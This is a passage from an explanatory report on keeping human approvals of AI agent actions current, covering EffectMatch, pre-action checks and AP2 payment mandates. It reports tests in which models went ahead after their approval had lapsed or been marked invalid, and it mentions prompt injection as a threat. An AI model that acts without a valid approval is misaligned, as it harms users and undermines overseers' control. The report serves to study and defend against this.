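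1. The application writes a manifest. This names the target (invoice 4711), the permitted change (its status goes from "pending" to "paid") and what must stay the same (every other record in the tables that EffectMatch watches).
2. The user, or a rule the company has set, confirms the manifest. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and one particular execution.
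3. When the agent is ready to act, EffectMatch checks that the state has not changed and the approval has not expired. It then marks the approval as used.
4. EffectMatch makes the change inside a database transaction, which it holds open so that it can still undo everything.
5. It lists the changes that the action actually made and compares them with the manifest.
6. If they match, it makes them permanent. If they don't, it undoes them. It records the result either way, and later steps of the task read that record before they start.

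If somebody blocks the vendor after the user approves the payment, the third step stops the payment, as long as the application treats the vendor's status as part of the task's state.

Once EffectMatch marks an approval as used, the approval stays used even if the program crashes. This prevents a restarted agent from paying twice. But if the program crashed before making the payment, the user has to approve it again. Asking again is worthwhile for a payment, but not for something harmless, such as renaming a draft.

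Comparing the result with the manifest catches problems that a check beforehand would miss. In the invoice example, the database automatically adds a notification when the status changes. The manifest doesn't permit a notification, so EffectMatch undoes both changes. In another example, an order contains a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case, and the customer wants to cancel whatever hasn't shipped. The manifest permits cancelling the phone case and refunding its price of 35, and requires the phone's record to stay the same. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result.

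In the folder example, a manifest could have listed the original 312 files by name, and the task's state could have included the date somebody last used the folder.

EffectMatch's database can check and save a change in one transaction. This is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the invoices. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a short-lived pass for this situation. The approval service confirms that the approval still stands and issues a pass for one exact change. The invoice service uses up the pass in the same step that saves the change.

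If the user withdraws the approval after the approval service issues the pass, the change can still go through until the pass expires. A shorter time limit reduces this risk, but the pass may then expire before an approved change goes through. When 16 requests for different items arrived together on cloud computers, about 96% finished with a pass lasting a tenth of a second, and all finished with a one-second pass. The pass can be this short even if the user took all night to answer, because its time limit starts after the answer.

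### What EffectMatch stopped and what it cost

The researchers tested EffectMatch on twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. They wrote down the approved outcome of each task in advance, then introduced faults, such as leaving out a change or altering a value. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. A conventional workflow, which undid its work only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 of the wrong runs.

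EffectMatch was also less strict than the conventional workflow about harmless mistakes. Making a change twice still left the right result in 27 of 36 runs. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while the conventional workflow rejected 12 of them because a tool had reported an error.

Other tests removed one protection at a time. When approvals were not tied to a particular execution, EffectMatch accepted 45 runs in which the approval belonged to a different execution, although the results of those runs were correct. Without the one-use rule, an attempt to repeat an action produced a duplicate effect in all 20 runs.

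These checks add little time compared with how long a person takes to answer. Across 18 tasks, EffectMatch took a median of 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but the tasks were so short that this added only 1.08 milliseconds. A stricter check on the ways an action could change a PostgreSQL database raised the median time from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds.

Writing the manifests probably takes more work. The researchers wrote the specifications for the twelve tasks by hand, and a company would need similar rules for every type of action its agents perform.

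A crash can also leave the agent stuck if it happens after the program has saved the correct result but before it has recorded that the action succeeded. The researchers stopped the program at this point in 90 runs, and EffectMatch held back the later steps every time. A user could therefore return to find the invoice paid but the rest of the job on hold until someone fixes the record.

EffectMatch can undo a change only if the service lets it hold the change open. On GitHub, it could only read the result afterwards, so it detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step, but the alterations stayed. For an email or a bank transfer, the checks before sending therefore matter most.

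### Six checks just before the effect

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) lists six things that software should check immediately before a consequential action, such as releasing a program or ordering circuit boards. Some of these checks guard against stale approvals, and others stop an agent from using an approval twice or for a different action.

| Check | Question | Problem it addresses |
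|---|---|---|
| Subject digest (a fingerprint of the file or other item) | Is the item identical to the one the person approved? | Staleness |
| Policy digest | Are the same rules in force? | Staleness |
| Authority and revocation | Does the approver still have the right to approve this, and does the approval still stand? | Staleness |
| Single use | Has the agent already used this approval? | Reuse |
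| Action and resource scope | Is this the approved action, on the approved item? | Reuse for something else |
| Dispatch guard | Do any remaining conditions for sending the action hold? | Either, depending on the condition |

Koch wants the software to perform these checks as a single step, so that nothing can change between them. All six checks could still pass for a blocked vendor's invoice if nobody had listed the vendor's status as a condition. Koch offers a design but has no results from its use in companies.

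Koch's approvals also have a time limit, but stored approvals often have no expiry of their own. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an audit of ten agent runtimes, lists an expiry among the properties an approval needs. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, keeps an approval without an expiry.

### Which changes matter

A change is material if the person might have answered differently had they known about it. An approval's age is a poor guide to whether such a change has occurred, since approvals went out of date at very different rates in the simulators that Shraga and colleagues used. Software can instead require an exact match, check conditions that someone has written down, or let a language model decide.

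Suppose a manager approves invoice 4711 and something changes before the agent pays it.

| What changes | Exact match on the invoice | Stated condition: the vendor is not blocked | A model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague corrects a spelling mistake in the invoice | Asks again unnecessarily | Pays | Probably pays |
| A colleague blocks the vendor | Misses the change and pays | Asks again | Asks again if it looks up the vendor |
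| The vendor sends a second invoice for the same work | Misses the change and pays | Misses the change and pays | Might notice if it looks at other invoices |

How well exact matching works depends on what the software compares. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured this in the history of 20 software projects. A person who approves a deployment often approves one file of instructions, but running that file makes the program read others. The table shows what would have happened to a standing approval over 5,251 ordinary commits, 542 of which changed at least one file that the deployment reads.

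| What the software compares | Commits after which it asks again | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the deployment reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole project | 5,251 | 0 |

Comparing every file the deployment reads is the best of these options because it catches every relevant commit, and the agent has to ask for approval again after only about one commit in ten. The share of relevant commits that a check on the approved file missed varied widely by project, and three projects accounted for 203 of the 296.

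Even so, in a project with ten commits a day, an approval has only about a one-in-three chance of staying valid for a day, if relevant changes are spread evenly among the commits.

Someone also has to list the files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do it, and 59 of their 62 records covered every file they should have. But two records for a Terraform deployment left out all 42 Terraform files, and the agents produced five different sets of files in 16 attempts at that deployment. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that software can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads, and treating the agent's list as a suggestion.

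Exact matching can be both too strict and too loose. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) replayed records of past reviews and reused an earlier decision only when the compared details were identical. This avoided 72% of reviews of writing suggestions and 16.8% of translation reviews, but just 0.9% of code reviews, because almost every code change is different. In about 38% of the avoided writing reviews, the reused decision differed from the writer's actual decision. The comparison covered the preceding text and the type of prompt, which evidently left out things that mattered to the writer.

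When an approval has stated conditions, the agent asks again only if a listed fact changes, so it can miss anything that nobody thought to list. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a rule that let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed checks on terminology and structure. In about 63% of the cases it let through, the rule's decision differed from that of the human editors. In some of those cases, editors had smoothed an awkward sentence or moved a phrase, and no condition covered either change.

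Conditions that are too broad make the software refuse harmless actions. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval depended on the version number of a whole support ticket. Changes to a field the agent had never read led to 16 refusals across five models. All five models also sent two approved changes together for the same ticket. The first change gave the ticket a new version number, which cancelled the approval for the second. When the conditions covered only the facts relevant to each action, the software accepted all nine harmless cases that a broader check had refused.

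A language model could in principle notice changes that nobody had listed, but only if it looks for them. Santos-Grueiro told agents to act only while their approval and its conditions still held, then changed something partway through the task. Without a notice of the change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead wrongly in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. The agents' tools could reveal only 14 of the changes, but Sonnet still went ahead wrongly after nine of those and GPT after eight. With a notice describing the change, Sonnet never went ahead wrongly and GPT did so once.

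How often a model would ask again also varies widely between models. In a separate test, the models saw whether each approval was still valid and could only go ahead or stop. GPT stopped in all 54 harmless cases. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, went ahead in all of them, but it also went ahead in 207 of 215 cases where the approval was marked as invalid. GPT may do better in practice, because it stopped in order to check again, which the test did not allow.

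These methods work best together. An exact match suits the details of the action, such as the amount and payee, because any change to them matters. Stated conditions suit the surrounding facts that clearly decide the answer. A model can look for other changes that matter and send the question back to the person, but it should not be able to overrule a failed condition. Koch sorts changes into "unchanged", "revalidation required", "stale" and "unknown", and reuses earlier evidence only when it is unchanged and the software has checked everything it depends on. Asking again after an "unknown" result is right for a payment or a deletion but excessive for a draft.

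### What the second question should show

If an agent repeats its question in the same words, the user may assume that the first answer got lost and say yes again. The user needs to see what has changed since the first question. In the folder example, the agent could write: "On Friday I asked to delete 312 files that nobody had used for 90 days. A colleague added 40 files on Saturday. Should I delete the original 312, all 352, or none?"

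This message includes both the old and the new facts, so the user doesn't have to remember Friday's question. It also offers a new choice, because the change has made "delete the folder" ambiguous.

The software can write such a message only if it saved the facts behind the original question. MasuGate records the facts that each rule used, and the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues keeps the earlier review so that the approver can see it again. The list of changes should come from records like these, not from the agent's memory, because Hossen's agents were inconsistent when they listed the files behind a deployment. None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions when they see what has changed.

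The agent may be able to do other useful work while it waits for the second answer. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, three models had finished a coding task when they lost their approval to publish the code to production. In 11 of 12 runs, they published it to staging instead, under a separate approval. The instructions had named that alternative, so the models did not have to decide what else was acceptable.

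The second answer can go stale too. If the question concerns money or stock, the system can reserve the amount it needs before asking again. For other facts, the user could add a condition to the answer, such as "delete the original 312 files if nobody opens any of them before Monday evening". The agent can check that condition just before it acts, and needs to ask a third time only if the condition isn't met.

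## Advance approval for purchases made while the buyer is away

A buyer can set conditions before the agent has anything to ask, instead of adding them to a late answer. The buyer states what the agent may buy, for how much and until when. If the agent finds an offer within those limits, it can pay at once.

Google announced a standard for advance approvals, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), on 16 September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in, is now developing it further. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker. It requires ordinary code, not a language model, to check what the buyer approved.

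### When the buyer is present

AP2 records an approval in two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the money. The company that holds the buyer's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks this mandate first, then the merchant's payment processor does, and the card network may too.

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase with the buyer present:

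1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final order.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the order to the buyer.
3. The buyer approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a token, which stands in for the card details.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
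6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order.

Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the merchant's signed order. Suppose the buyer leaves the request open overnight, the merchant replaces the order with a more expensive one at 8:00, and the buyer approves the request at 9:00. The fingerprints no longer match, so the merchant must return an error instead of completing the sale.

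### When the buyer is away

A buyer who will be away signs open mandates, which contain limits instead of a final order. They also contain the agent's key, so that nobody else can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it writes and signs closed mandates for that exact order. It sends these with the open mandates, and the merchant and the payment companies check that the order is within the buyer's limits.

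AP2's *Payment Mandate* has limits for the amount, payee, payment method and payment date. Its *Checkout Mandate* has limits only for the merchant and the items. Developers can add other kinds of limit, but a checker must treat an order as failing any limit it doesn't recognise.

Each mandate can also have an expiry time. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest time that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates last one hour. But the expiry is optional, so a careless developer could leave it out. AP2 also lets an agent reuse a payment mandate, for instance once a month, and the maximum number of payments is optional too. A reusable mandate with neither limit would be much like a subscription that renews automatically.

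If an order fails a check, the checker must send the agent a signed receipt with an error code. AP2's *Agent Authorization* makes some errors final, including `invalid_mandate`, which means the mandate doesn't cover the purchase. Another error, `unresolved_constraint`, means the checker couldn't confirm that the order meets the limits. After this error, the agent may ask the buyer to approve the exact order, as if the buyer had been present from the start.

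The agent must not use the same open mandate for another order until it has a receipt showing that the first order was refused. A lost receipt doesn't count as a refusal. Without this rule, the agent could buy tickets from two sellers at once.

### Two tickets by Friday at 18:00

Suppose that on Monday at 18:00 a buyer asks an agent to get two tickets for a particular concert at no more than $200 each. The approval is valid until Friday at 18:00. The checkout mandate specifies the seller, the ticket's product number and a quantity of two. The payment mandate has a limit of $400, because AP2's amount limit applies to the whole payment.

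| Offer | Total | Within the $400 limit? | Before the expiry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $190 each on Thursday | $380 | Yes | Yes | The agent buys the tickets without asking |
| $210 each on Thursday | $420 | No | Yes | The wallet refuses to issue a token |
| $190 each on Saturday | $380 | Yes | No | The wallet refuses, although the price is acceptable |

At $210, the buyer might have been willing to pay the extra $20. Before sending anything to the wallet, a sensible agent would check the price against the limit and ask the buyer about the new offer. But the decision is then deferred like any other, and the tickets may sell out before the buyer answers.

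Saturday's refusal may also disappoint the buyer, but it is justified because the buyer was entitled to assume that the agent had stopped looking after 18:00 on Friday, and may have bought tickets elsewhere or made other plans. AP2 has no separate error for an expired mandate, so this presumably counts as a failed mandate verification, which is a final error.

The $400 limit on the total doesn't quite match the buyer's limit of $200 per ticket. It would allow a $150 ticket and a $250 ticket, and it would block two $190 tickets with a $30 booking fee, which come to $410.

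### The concert moves to another city

On Wednesday the organiser moves the concert to a city 300 miles away. The seller changes the venue on its website but keeps the product number. On Thursday the agent finds two tickets at $190. The seller, product number, quantity, total and date are all within the limits, so the agent buys tickets that the buyer can't use.

The checks could miss the move even if the buyer had signed a mandate naming the original city, because AP2 stores a title alongside each product number but compares only the numbers. The title could still help the buyer in a dispute, since AP2 lets the parties use the mandates and receipts as evidence. If the title included the city, it would show that the buyer had agreed to a different concert.

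An agent that noticed the new venue could choose not to buy, because a mandate allows a purchase but doesn't require it. Rechecking the venue and date just before paying would be more reliable. The seller could also give the moved concert a new product number, which would make the old mandate fail.

Some wishes are hard to turn into limits even when nothing changes. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but the position can be checked only if the seller gives each part of the venue its own product number and the buyer approves a list of them. A merchant that isn't sure it can supply what the buyer wants can require the buyer to return and confirm, but a merchant that has moved a concert may see no reason for doubt.

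### The European rule of dynamic linking

European payment law has an older and stricter way to tie an approval to a purchase, called dynamic linking. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank shows the amount and the payee, and the approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee.

The table compares this with AP2 for a ticket that cost $190 when the buyer gave approval. In the last column, the buyer approved a limit of $200 for one ticket.

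| What changes before payment | Dynamic linking | AP2, buyer present | AP2, buyer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price falls to $180 | Asks again | Asks again | Buys |
| The price rises to $210 | Asks again | Asks again | Refuses |
| A different seller has the ticket | Asks again | Asks again | Buys only if the buyer listed that seller |
| The concert moves, at the same price | Pays | Asks again if the signed order names the city | Buys |

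Dynamic linking protects the customer from paying more than they agreed to or paying somebody else. It also rejects a lower price, which almost any buyer would welcome, and it doesn't detect a change in what the customer is buying, because the authentication code doesn't cover that. When the buyer is present, AP2 also covers the goods, because it computes the fingerprint from the whole order.

An open mandate is hard to reconcile with the European rule because it has no exact amount when the buyer signs it, so a bank might still want the customer to approve the final price. AP2 allows for this by letting a card issuer demand an extra check from the buyer. If the buyer is away, the purchase then has to wait.

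### Purchase confirmations in Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots currently require the buyer to be present. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a way for Dots to pay that requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI launched this payment method on 13 November, initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

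A purchase through the wallet therefore can't go through if the user doesn't respond. It is less clear how long an unanswered request stays open, or whether a Dot checks the price again when a late approval arrives. If a user waited until Saturday to approve Thursday's request for $190 tickets, the Dot would need to check the price again, unless the seller or the card network refused a changed total.

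It is also unclear how Meta's personal agent, Muse, treats a purchase confirmation that nobody answers. This matters because shopping was Muse's most common use and purchases averaged more than $200, according to Meta, as reported in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026).

OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Approving a category allows a much wider range of purchases than approving a product number. A user who allows "concert tickets up to $400 this month" has approved tickets even if the concert has been moved, the band is the wrong one or the seats are behind a pillar.

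Limits also help only if the companies handling the payment can see them. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is drafting a framework for sharing this information. A purchase within the limits can still fail if the shop refuses agents, as Amazon does, or if a fraud system wrongly flags the purchase as fraud.

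### When limits are better than a late question

With advance approval, the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer or treat silence as consent, because the buyer has already made an express decision. But the buyer makes that decision before seeing the offer. A buyer who is asked late can still look at the new venue and say no, whereas a mandate requires the buyer to think of the venue on Monday, when there is no reason to expect a change.

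Which is better depends on how likely such a surprise is. Let *p* be the chance that something the limits don't cover has made the purchase a mistake, and *L* the loss if the agent buys anyway. Let *G* be the buyer's gain from a good purchase, and *s* the chance that the tickets are still available when a late answer arrives. If the buyer would spot the problem when asked, the mandate is better on average when

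*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) × *G*.

Suppose the two tickets cost $380 and are worth $500 to the buyer, so a good purchase gains $120. If the buyer can't attend or get a refund, the loss is $380. If half of all late answers arrive after the tickets have sold out, advance approval is better than waiting for an answer as long as the chance of that loss is below about 14%.

That chance depends largely on when the mandate expires. If a surprise of this kind happens at random, once in 100 days on average, the chance of one within four days is about 4%, so the buyer is better off signing the mandate. Over 30 days the chance is 26%, and a buyer whose agent might not find tickets until the end of the month would do better to have it ask. On these figures, the two methods are equally good when the mandate lasts about two weeks.

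Refunds change the result far more than a shorter expiry does. If the seller refunds tickets for a moved concert, and the buyer values the trouble of claiming the money at only $20, the mandate is better unless the chance of a surprise is above 75%. An agent could therefore use a mandate for refundable tickets and ask before buying nonrefundable ones.
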